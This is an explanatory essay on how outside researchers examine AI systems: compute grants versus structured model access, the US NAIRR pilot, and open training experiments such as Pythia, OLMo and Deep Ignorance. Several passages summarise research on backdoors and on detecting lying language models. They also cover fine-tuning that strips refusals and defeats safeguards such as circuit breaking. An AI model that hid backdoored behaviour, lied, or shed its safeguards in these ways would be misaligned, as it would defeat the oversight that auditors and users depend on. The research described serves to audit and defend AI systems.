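# Model access or computing power: two ways to let outsiders examine AI systems

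## Compute and model access: what each gives an outside researcher

Independent scrutiny of artificial intelligence is the examination of an AI system by people whom its developer neither employs nor directs. These include academics, non-profit testing groups, government institutes and commercial auditors. They need either enough computing power to train and run their own models or permission to use someone else's, and both are hard to get. Governments, universities and AI companies run schemes that provide one or the other. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to frontier AI, lists the researcher access programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that sell AI models. It also lists the allocations of the NAIRR Pilot, a trial of a national AI research resource in the United States, and the computing programme of the Connecticut AI Alliance.

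### How a model is made, and what there is to see

A language model is a large network of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the weights step by step so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and budget for it in GPU-hours (one hour of one AI processor). The developer usually saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training.

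The company then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests. In the last stage, deployment, the company puts the model on its own servers, often adds separate filters that block certain questions and answers, and sells access to it through a website or an API, an interface that lets other people's programs send requests.

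Each stage leaves something that an outsider might want to look at. The training data can explain where a bad habit came from, and a row of checkpoints can show when it appeared. Running the model produces activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network as it handles a particular input. At the end of the calculation the network gives every possible next word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

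*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The software then picks a word according to those probabilities. An ordinary user sees the word and nothing else.

A model can often do much more than its users see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers try to remove harmful abilities by fine-tuning, but the abilities come back when someone words a request cleverly enough or fine-tunes the model again on a few new examples. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the ability.

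### Raw compute

Raw compute is processor time that researchers may use to train or run models of their choice. They control every stage, including the choice of data, and they keep all the checkpoints and the weights. They can also test directly whether some feature of the data causes a behaviour, by training the same model twice, leaving one class of documents out of the second run, and comparing the results. Inspecting a finished model cannot fully substitute for this experiment.

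No AI company has to agree to any of this, although whoever runs the computers has to grant the hours. The drawback is that the result is her own model. She can also run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and look at its insides as closely as she likes. Neither gives her a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps, and many of the most widely used products run on closed models. (The National Deep Inference Fabric, which lends researchers a view of models' insides, does not change this, because it hosts models whose weights are already public.)

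An outside researcher's own model will usually be smaller, too. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane argued that academics had fallen so far behind industry in computing power that it no longer made sense for them to compete to build the strongest models, and that they should use their skills to understand the models companies build. This division of labour is reasonable only if companies open those models far enough for academics to understand them.

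### Structured access

Structured access is the use of a model that someone else hosts, under set limits, without receiving a copy of it. Shevlane (2022) named the arrangement in *Structured Access*. The debate at the time was about which research outputs developers should publish. Shevlane thought this overlooked that a model is both information and a tool. As a file of weights, it is information that people can inspect, copy and pass on. When run on the right computer, it is a tool. A developer can keep the file and let others use the tool within limits, much as a keycard lets its holder into only certain rooms of a building.

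Holding back part of the information does not achieve the same thing. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could generate nothing without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of the model. Shevlane argues more generally that no amount of technical know-how is enough for the good uses of a technology but too little for the bad ones.

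He divides the limits into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, allowed customers to extract keywords from a passage, forbade spam, and left social media posts to case-by-case review. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round those rules by retraining the model or building a copy. Hosting the model prevents most of this by itself, since the user has no file to alter. The host can also watch what people ask, change the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

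Shevlane wanted researchers to get more access than customers do. He suggested that developers run researchers' analysis tools on the model and send back the results. He also suggested offering researchers checkpoints from earlier in training and special logins with deeper access.

Shevlane acknowledges the objection that all this concentrates power in the developer. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, but such institutions barely existed when he wrote. Four years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, found that outsiders' access still depended on the developer's discretion. Shevlane also argues that publishing a model isn't democratic either, because it lets each user do as they like with the model but gives them no say over what everyone else does. That seems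 right, but it doesn't help a researcher whose application a company turns down.

### Four depths of access

Hosted models differ widely in how much of them outsiders can examine. Researchers borrowed three of the usual terms for types of access from software testing, and Casper and colleagues added "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the outsider gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs | How often does the model answer factual questions falsely? |
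| Grey-box | Black-box access plus limited extras, such as output probabilities, some internal values or fine-tuning | How likely is a harmful reply that is too rare to turn up in ordinary testing? |
| White-box | Full access to the weights and internal computations | Does the model register a user's politics, so that it could pander to them? |
| Outside-the-box | What surrounds the model: training data, code, internal test results, staff | Did the training data contain abusive material? |

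Researchers have done useful work with black-box access alone, including tests of how truthful GPT-3 was. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the specific system under audit and not just a description of it. Its claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong. Brundage and colleagues report that companies have swapped in weaker versions of a model without telling the evaluators when their servers were overloaded, and have updated models in the middle of a test. Black-box testing can find failures, but it cannot show that there are none, because the possible inputs are practically endless.

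Grey-box access helps testers measure rare events. Suppose a model would begin a dangerous answer with a certain word once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only outputs needs 10,000 attempts on average to see this happen once, while a tester who can read the word's probability gets 0.0001 from a single query. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of direct estimation as a main reason to let evaluators see probabilities.

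The white-box question in the table comes from Casper and colleagues. An auditor suspects that a model tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. With outputs alone, the most she can do to rule this out is collect conversations in which it did not happen. If she also has the model's activations, its internal numbers, she can train a small classifier to guess from them which sort of user the model is talking to. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence than the conversations, though not proof, since a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which outsiders run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. Structured access can in principle allow this.

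Outside researchers could not reliably find out what is in a model's training data by querying the model, no matter how many queries they ran. Auditors who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

The labels are less consistent than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues put it outside the box. Chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is black-box in one of the two 2026 papers and grey-box in the other. Those papers also disagree about "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse. So a report that evaluators had "grey-box access" means little unless readers know what the evaluators could do. Grey-box seems the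 best label for fine-tuning when the company runs the training and keeps the weights.

### Information, time and the auditor's own resources

Charnock and colleagues consider model information and time as well as depth of access. Model information covers the training data, the set-up in which the company deploys the model, its internal test results and its safeguards, and they grade how much of each a company discloses. For training data, the lowest grade includes a list of the topics that the company excluded, and the highest lets evaluators run controlled searches of the data itself. They contrast the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations with the single week that outside evaluators had for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find the obvious problems but lack the time to design new tests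 or repeat the ones that failed.

Brundage and colleagues tie the strength of an evaluation's conclusions to these dimensions. Their lowest level of assurance takes a few weeks, mostly through an API. Evaluators can then say they found no evidence of a particular danger, but they largely take the company at its word. The next level takes months and adds grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews, which is enough to catch a company that shows only its favourable results. The third level adds white-box access and takes several years. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged it not yet feasible, and Charnock and colleagues wrote that they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Brundage and colleagues very roughly price the lowest level at $300,000–$600,000 and the highest two at several million dollars a year.

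Researchers disagree about whether one resource can make up for another. Charnock and colleagues think that it generally cannot. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, is very hard to find from a model's outputs, even with the entire training set. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the question in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how deep the probe's access to the target model went, how many queries it had, and how large it was. They call the probe's size "compute". This is unrelated to the computing power needed to train a rival model, and their largest probe had only 200,000 parameters.

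One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Queries and probe size mattered more than access, as expected, because the gap is an average of outputs and more outputs give a better estimate. In another task, the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input, and access to the model's internals was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, access to a first hidden layer made the crucial difference, while more data or compute helped modestly. The fairness and cheating audits used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the size of the trade-off between resources and access may not carry over to commercial systems. Still, it is plausible that extra resources can replace access when the answer lies in the outputs but are a poor replacement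 when the developer may be falsifying them.

### What each route costs the researcher

Compute lets a researcher work independently of the AI companies, but on a different model from the one the public uses. Structured access lets her study the real model, but on terms that the host sets and can revise. Shevlane counted the host's power to withdraw access as a safety feature, which it is, but that power also makes the research fragile. A scientist cannot repeat an experiment on a model that the company has retired, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access to its next model may feel pressure to soften what they write about the current one. The tension between access and independence is greatest for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Goyal and colleagues contrast these evaluators,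 who are few and have a great deal of access, with a larger body of auditors who see less and are more independent. A 2022 proposal to include models as well as computing in the US national research resource would have given researchers both kinds of help from one public source.

### Three ways that capability can spread

Providing either compute or model access could also lead to proliferation, meaning that people gain a dangerous capability they would not otherwise have. This can happen by three routes, and precautions against one do little against the others.

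Access is hardest to undo once someone has copied the weights. Whoever holds them can run the model and train away its refusals. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, stress that people can share a published model worldwide, that nobody can recall it, and that governments and developers can no longer track who is using it and for what. Stealing the weights or rebuilding a model from its answers has much the same effect.

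A researcher can also use granted compute to train a new model. Nothing leaks from any company, because the capability is new. The size of the grant roughly limits what she can build, and the compute operator can refuse a worrying project in advance. Cutting off her compute later does not remove a model she has already trained and saved.

The remaining route to harm is misuse of a hosted model, in which someone with a login asks it for help with, say, a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could do this with a helpful-only version, so access that is useful for research can also be misused. The host can limit the damage by logging requests and closing the account, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given.

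The main risk of structured access is that someone will use the model for harm. The risk that someone will copy the model also grows as the interface exposes more of its internal numbers. With raw compute, the main risk is that someone will use it to build new models. A researcher who uses compute to study a small model of a kind that is already public adds very little to any of these risks.

### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

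Schemes that look alike on paper can differ a good deal in practice, and four questions bring the differences out.

1. What could the outsiders examine? This covers the depth of access, the information and time that came with it, and whether the model was the one that the public uses.
2. What did they find? An arrangement may promise a great deal and produce little, and a modest one may turn up something that the developer had missed.
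3. Who could refuse or withdraw the means? It may be a company, a public body that allots computer time, or, once a researcher has downloaded the weights, nobody.
4. What dangerous capability could escape, and by which of the three routes?

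## The US National AI Research Resource: the proposal to add models to compute

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is an American programme that gives researchers outside the big AI companies the means to work on AI. Its early supporters wanted a public body that would provide computing power, either by running its own computers or by handing out credits for commercial ones, and would open some government datasets to academics. Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, to set up a task force to design the resource. In 2022, while the task force was still working, three researchers proposed that the resource also offer access to finished AI models.

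### How far universities had fallen behind

The worry behind the plan was that companies had far more computing power than universities. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap in several ways. One measure covered about 650 notable models and focused on the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers built around 81% of them in 2022. Famous models tend to come from companies and could have skewed the count, so the paper excluded models that were notable only because many people used them.

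The gap is widest for language models and image generators. Of the 23 models with more than a billion weights that appeared in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one. The largest model of this general type from an academic-led team, ProtT5-XXL, ran on Oak Ridge National Laboratory's supercomputers and still used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest. Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware reported in papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and found that teams with industry members used hardware five times as powerful as other teams did.

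Academics seem to have moved away from the subjects that need the most computing power. Across about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, a 10% rise in a topic's use of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%. These are correlations, which company salaries and private datasets could partly explain.

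Besiroglu and colleagues argue that all this reduces scrutiny. Companies test their products and see how they behave with millions of users, which academics cannot. But customers have trouble judging an AI system's risks, so companies have only a weak market incentive to look for faults, and they can profit more from being first to market than from being careful. Academics can also publish unwelcome results more safely than company employees can. The paper cites a 2021 critique of large language models, after which one of the critique's Google authors reportedly lost her job.

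The closest thing to a measurement here is the rate of code release. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, 81% of all-academic teams published their code, compared with an estimated 49% or so for an all-industry team. The paper describes this as "32% less likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points. With only 94 papers, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Code release is also only a proxy for scrutiny, since nobody counted the faults outsiders found or missed. Fewer people can plausibly check a model when fewer can build one or see its code, but the paper does not show by how much.

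One of its own findings suggests that access to existing models would help researchers who cannot afford to train their own. After Google published the language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

### The case for adding models

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, published *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane in April 2022, before those figures appeared. Shevlane had introduced the term "structured access" earlier that year, and the proposal applies his idea to a public institution.

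The proposal starts from a forecast that companies would train more and more of the important models and let outsiders use them only through an API. Anderljung and colleagues gave five reasons to expect this.

1. Training a leading model from scratch cost too much for anyone with a modest budget. They put the cost of PaLM, Google's new language model, at between $9 million and $17 million, and the compute used to train leading models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2012.
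2. Research on a finished model is cheap. The money that paid for training GPT-3 could instead have paid for the model to write up to 56 billion words, 14 times the length of the English Wikipedia.
3. Companies had good reasons not to hand out copies. A published model is harder to charge for, and its developer has a harder time preventing misuse.
4. Running a large model takes engineers and specialised hardware, which universities often lack. An API spares researchers the trouble.
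5. Academics might increasingly want to examine models rather than build them. People who accept lower pay to stay in universities tend to care about how things work, and they are more likely to be wary of the profit motive in private laboratories.

If the forecast was right, a resource that offered only compute and data would leave out what academics most needed. Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommended that NAIRR build a platform where researchers could study large models through an API, with safeguards against misuse. They also wanted researchers to be able to use their NAIRR compute budgets on such models, even when a company hosted them, and they asked NAIRR to look for ways to persuade companies, universities and government agencies to put models on the platform.

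The platform would host some models and forward requests to others hosted by their developers. Users could compare the outputs of several models, fine-tune the models and study their internals remotely. Most models would be easy to access, but researchers would have to apply to use those with a high potential for misuse. NAIRR could restrict what users asked of those models, and it would watch for suspicious patterns, such as someone generating political text in bulk.

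The proposal acknowledged that getting access to the models would be the hardest part. NAIRR could expect anyone who trained a model on its computers to share it, and the government could require access to its own high-stakes systems. The proposal offered companies only inducements: a better reputation, the chance that outsiders would find faults in their models, payment, and strong security for trade secrets. It suggested starting with academics, who would be more willing to share, and approaching companies once the platform worked.

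*Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) made the same recommendations to the task force that June, and added that larger grants of compute should come with stricter review. All these training costs are rough. By then, Heim and Anderljung's upper estimate of PaLM's training cost had risen from $17 million to $23 million.

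### What $9.5 million buys

The proposal's cost comparison uses a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, in which researchers gave the model the beginnings of texts and read how it continued them. Anderljung and colleagues assumed that the study took fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), with replies of the same length. That makes at most about 400,000 tokens, which would cost $24 at OpenAI's price of $0.06 per thousand. They rounded this up to $100.

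They then estimated the number of AI doctoral students in the United States. About 4,700 graduate each year and the degree takes about four years, which gives roughly 19,000 students. Enough compute for five such studies each would cost

19,000 students × 5 studies × $100 = $9.5 million

This is about the cost of training Gopher, a language model that the British company DeepMind developed in 2021 (estimated at about $9.2 million). The margin is larger than it looks, because at $24 a study the same money would pay for about 20 studies per student.

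The arithmetic is correct that a great many people can study a model's outputs for the price of training one model, but it doesn't apply to other kinds of study. The bias study is black-box research. A researcher who wants to know whether the bias came from a particular class of documents needs the training data and, to be certain, a second training run. She would then have to pay for training again, though a smaller model might be enough. A researcher who wants to find where the model represents religion needs its activations, which she can't buy with any number of $100 grants if the company doesn't offer them.

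The comparison should also spread the cost of the training run over later studies, rather than treat the run as if one group would use it once. A public run could leave behind a model, its data and its checkpoints, which anyone could study for years. The studies it counts also depend on someone else having paid to train GPT-3.

Compute is also often a small part of the cost of an examination. $9.5 million would pay for between 15 and 32 company audits at the lowest level Brundage and colleagues describe, using their rough price. An audit covers far more than a single paper on bias, and much of the money goes to skilled people and their time, so compute credits will not make up for a shortage of either.

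### Where the forecast went wrong

Anderljung and colleagues were right about the most capable commercial models, since OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to theirs and do not release the weights. Anderljung and colleagues were also right that academics would come to rely on models they had not trained, although the best evidence for this, the BERT papers, concerns a model that anyone could download.

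They wrongly expected companies to grow steadily more reluctant to publish weights. Several companies have since released open-weight models far stronger than GPT-3. Besiroglu and colleagues, writing two years later, expected such releases to continue and listed commercial motives: outsiders test and improve the model for free, new employees already know the company's tools, and the company can sell products that work with the model.

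A researcher with enough computing power can now study a strong model from the inside without asking its developer, so compute is more useful for scrutinising models than the 2022 proposal implied. A platform with special access is now needed mostly for closed models, whose owners have the least reason to hand them to a public host. The National Deep Inference Fabric, the closest thing to such a platform that anyone has built, offers only models whose weights are already public.

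### What the pilot supplies

NSF launched a pilot version of NAIRR in January 2024 with other federal agencies, companies and non-profits. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported some of the companies' pledges. Nvidia offered $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its cloud computers. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic gave 10 researchers working on climate change access to its model Claude through the API. At the 2022 estimate of $100 a study, OpenAI's full $1 million would have covered 10,000 small studies.

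So the pilot adopted a version of the recommendation that researchers should be able to spend public allocations on hosted models. These credits make queries cheaper, but by themselves they do not let researchers see anything that paying customers cannot. The pilot's users have black-box access to closed models, plus any extras the company's API includes, and they can use open-weight models however they like on the pilot's machines.

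The machines are useful but not enormous. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the hardware as of January 2026. Five federally supported systems had about 1,360 Nvidia H100 processors, counting those in Nvidia's combined Grace Hopper chip, and the federally supported machines also had about 2,100 older Nvidia processors. NAIRR projects cannot have had all of these, because some of the systems also serve other scientists. Heim and Anderljung note that Google trained PaLM on thousands of chips for more than 64 days. An H100 is faster than the chips Google used, but a university group on a shared system will still be training small or medium-sized models.

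The pilot's first open call drew more than 150 requests, according to Antypas (2024) in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*. She quoted one researcher on their university's computers: "We barely have enough to train the smallest models." In May 2024 NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects. NSF's director said then that reviewers had approved of 50, but that the pilot did not yet have the resources to support them all at scale, FedScoop reported in *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, gives a figure of about 900 that includes educators.

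### Who can say no

An applicant writes a proposal of under three pages, and two or more reviewers read it. A committee then matches the successful projects to machines and credits. Dahan and colleagues explain that every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on this committee. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask the organisers to hide their proposals from the other partners. Grants last up to a year.

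This is sensible for most projects, because the suppliers know what their systems can do, but it is awkward for researchers who want to examine a supplier's own model. They cannot use the option to hide their proposal, since the credits come from the company. The company's representative may see their plans before they start and may help decide whether they get the credits. This is a weakness in the design, whether or not any company has taken advantage of it.

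Companies can also stop contributing. Nvidia's cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud were all "on pause" in the list that Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) had already listed them that way the previous September. The pause may only mean that researchers had used up what these companies had promised. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, a notice to applicants from one of the federal laboratories involved, warned that resources would drop out as projects claimed them. Either way, researchers who had planned their work around the largest gift at the launch could no longer apply for it two years later, though the federal machines were still available.

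### How many projects examine AI

Nobody seems to have published what share of the 800 projects examine AI systems rather than use AI for something else. NSF's September totals do not separate the two. The pilot's website lists its awards, so someone could go through them and count.

The calls for proposals suggest that scrutiny of AI systems lost its priority early on. In the instructions for its first call, the NAIRR Pilot gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and asked for projects that tested and evaluated AI systems, made models easier to interpret or protected them against attack. The call that opened in May 2024 had 13 focus areas. According to Argonne's notice, AI safety, reliability, security and privacy shared one of them, while most of the others concerned uses of AI in fields such as cancer treatment, agriculture and manufacturing. By January 2026 there were six areas,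 and the first included interpretability, security and trust in the same sentence as AI methods for scientific discovery.

The projects that the organisers chose to publicise are similarly mixed. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions AI safety alongside deepfake detection and medical diagnosis. One first-round project, by Vivek Srikumar at the University of Utah, evaluates accuracy and robustness. In another, described in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, researchers tested AI on untying knots and found that it did well on simple ones but worse on more complex ones. A University of Michigan team instead used Nvidia's and Microsoft's clouds and OpenAI's models to look for energy storage materials, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

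IBM works closely with a few selected projects under the pilot. Those in the AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program* include CLEARBOX, a Boston University project on interpreting models that handle more than text. Other projects in the program focus on building AI agents and making models run more efficiently.

Probably a minority of the pilot's projects examine AI systems, and a smaller minority examine the closed models that most people use. The pilot had other purposes too, so this is not a failure by its own standards. But it makes the total number of projects a poor measure of how much independent scrutiny the pilot has produced. A better measure would be whether anyone found a fault that a developer had missed, and the published highlights include little information about that.

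### What could escape

The pilot adds little to the spread of dangerous capabilities. A researcher with a one-year grant of time on shared computers is unlikely to train anything close to the strongest models, and the companies that build those models still hold the weights and can monitor how people use them.

In 2022, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that NAIRR host risky academic models so that academics could share them without releasing the weights. The pilot instead requires researchers to make their "research products" openly available, and one of its stated aims is to create open-source models. Open release makes the work easier to check and is reasonable at the pilot's present scale. It would be harder to defend if grants grew large enough to produce models with serious potential for misuse. Heim and Anderljung proposed stricter review of larger grants as a precaution against that.

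### Law and money

The pilot began under an executive order from President Biden and continued after President Trump revoked the order. Its legal footing was still weak, as Congress had not fully authorised or funded NAIRR when *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* appeared in June 2025.

In September 2026 NSF gave the programme a more permanent organisation by awarding $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The new centre will operate a national portal, train users, and coordinate computing, data, models and software from many suppliers. Bruch lists improving AI interpretability, security and trust as one of NAIRR's four goals. The award comes to $7 million a year, less than the estimated cost of training Gopher, and it pays for running the service rather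 than for many new processors.

More computing may also come from a $100 million programme for up to 10 regional computing hubs, which NSF announced in the summer of 2026. NSF will fund coordination, staff and training, while states, universities, companies and philanthropists pool resources to build and run the machines. NSF says the programme is meant to support scientific discovery with AI, and it mainly promises more compute.

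The idea of adding models remains in the CREATE AI Act, a bill that would establish NAIRR in law. Four senators, two from each party, reintroduced it in 2026. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* lists structured access to AI models among the resources that the bill would require NAIRR to offer, along with datasets, training and facilities for testing AI. Under that wording, NSF would have to decide how deep the access went and how to persuade companies to grant it. Congress has not passed the bill, and NAIRR still had no permanent status when the operations centre opened, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

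## Training models on public clusters: Isambard-AI, Pythia and OLMo

A few groups outside the largest AI companies have used computing time to train a model again with one thing changed, an experiment that access to a finished model does not allow. They have also published the models. Britain's public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, is large enough for many more such experiments.

### Pythia: rerunning the end of training

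EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led the best-known early project, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). It released 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The group trained one set of eight on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Each model processed about 300 billion tokens, and the models in each set processed the same text in the same order. The group published 154 checkpoints per model, and tools that show exactly which text a model had processed by each checkpoint.

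A common rule of thumb for the compute of a training run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. It gives about 2 × 10²² FLOP for the largest Pythia model.

Biderman and colleagues used the models to test whether the pronouns in training text cause gender bias. They repeated the last 7% of training for four of the models, using the same text but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. On a test that matches pronouns to occupations, the retrained models made the stereotyped choice less often at every size. The 6.9-billion-weight model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. A second test also found less bias, though its scores were noisy. The models' general language ability barely changed.

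The text, its order and the starting weights were otherwise identical, so the change in pronouns explains the difference. Two models from different developers would differ in many other ways, so comparing them could not isolate one cause.

Two further studies in the paper used the training records but needed no new training. In one, the researchers gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages turned up at a steady rate throughout training, although the researchers had expected more of them among passages that came late in training. The pattern was close to a Poisson process, in which the chance of finding *k* memorised passages in a batch of text is λᵏe^(−λ)/*k*!, with the same average λ from start to finish. A developer therefore can't keep a model from memorising private text by moving that text to a different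 point in training.

The other study tracked how accuracy on arithmetic and trivia questions depended on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text. The link emerged only in models with at least 2.8 billion weights, and only after about 45% of training.

A researcher with only the finished weights could not have answered any of these questions. But a company could let outsiders answer the last two by opening its data and checkpoints, which takes very little computing. Only the pronoun experiment needed computing power for training. Some of the credit that public computing gets for studies like these belongs to published data.

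### Olmo: the record of a training run

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is an American non-profit that publishes these records for larger and more modern models. Its first release, described in *OLMo* (2024), included more than 500 checkpoints of models with one billion and seven billion weights, the whole training corpus, and tools for finding out which text a model was trained on at each step. Ai2 announced a new generation in *Olmo 3* in November 2025 and released an update, Olmo 3.1, that December.

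The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) shows how useful the intermediate stages are. By the end of the main stage of pre-training, the seven-billion-weight model had been trained on 5.9 trillion tokens and scored 23.5 on a set of mathematics tests. Ai2 then trained it on about 100 billion more tokens, with extra science, mathematics and code. This added less than 2% to its training text, but the mathematics score rose to 59.8 and the programming score rose from 19.8 to 31.9. A final stage, which prepared the model for longer documents, lowered the mathematics score to 54.4. Someone who saw only the finished model could not tell that a small, late batch of text accounted for most of that score.

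Outsiders can also examine the later steps of training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which used these models, lists four public versions of Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion weights: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on example answers, the model after further training on which of two answers people prefer, and the finished assistant. If the assistant has a bad habit, a researcher can test all four versions to find the step at which it appeared.

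Ai2's newest suite, announced in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026, goes back to Pythia's design. It has five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2 says Pythia has been very useful but that language models have changed a lot since 2023. The Olmicro models share one architecture and one training recipe, and researchers can branch off from any checkpoint to try a different recipe, much as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns.

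Ai2 also reports that independent researchers have used its open models and data to find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text. Ai2 is describing its own project, and doesn't say how many of these faults anyone has since found in commercial models.

### Deep Ignorance: leaving out hazardous material

Fine-tuning can often undo an open-weight model's safeguards within a few hundred steps. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues asked whether a model would resist such fine-tuning better if it had never been trained on the dangerous material. The team came from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

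The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, using the same design as Pythia's model of that size. They trained each on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more with a larger share of science and instructions. The baseline model's data was unfiltered. For the other models, they first removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter started with a list of 6,178 technical terms. The stricter version dropped every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage and 9.36% from the last one. The gentler version did the same in the main stage, but in the last stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier model that checked whether each one was actually about the topic. That cut the share removed in the last stage to 4.96%. Extra text replaced what was removed, so every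 model was trained on the same amount. Even the version of the filter that used the most compute added less than 1% to the total.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Many of the questions contain clues to their answers, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The researchers therefore excluded the questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the baseline scored 43.2%, the strictly filtered model 34.7% and the gently filtered one 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a harder version, where a model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge.

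The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. These models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after pre-training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing of harmful topics becomes incoherent. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge in filtered models.

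A filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave it one, as a search tool would. None of the defences they tried, alone or together, withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

An examiner with white-box access to the baseline could have measured its knowledge and how easily fine-tuning changed it, but finding out how it would have differed without 8% of its training data required training another model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that several leading developers say they filter harmful text from their pre-training data, but none has given precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked. An independent experiment at least measures what filtering can do.

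Each training run took about 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, or 15,632 GPU-hours, about five days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token would give a lower figure. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32, mostly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. All of the project's pre-training ran under a contract worth $476,000. The attacks took far less computing, about 17 hours on two chips. The team published the models, so other researchers can test the filtered ones without paying to train them.

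### How far the results carry to larger models

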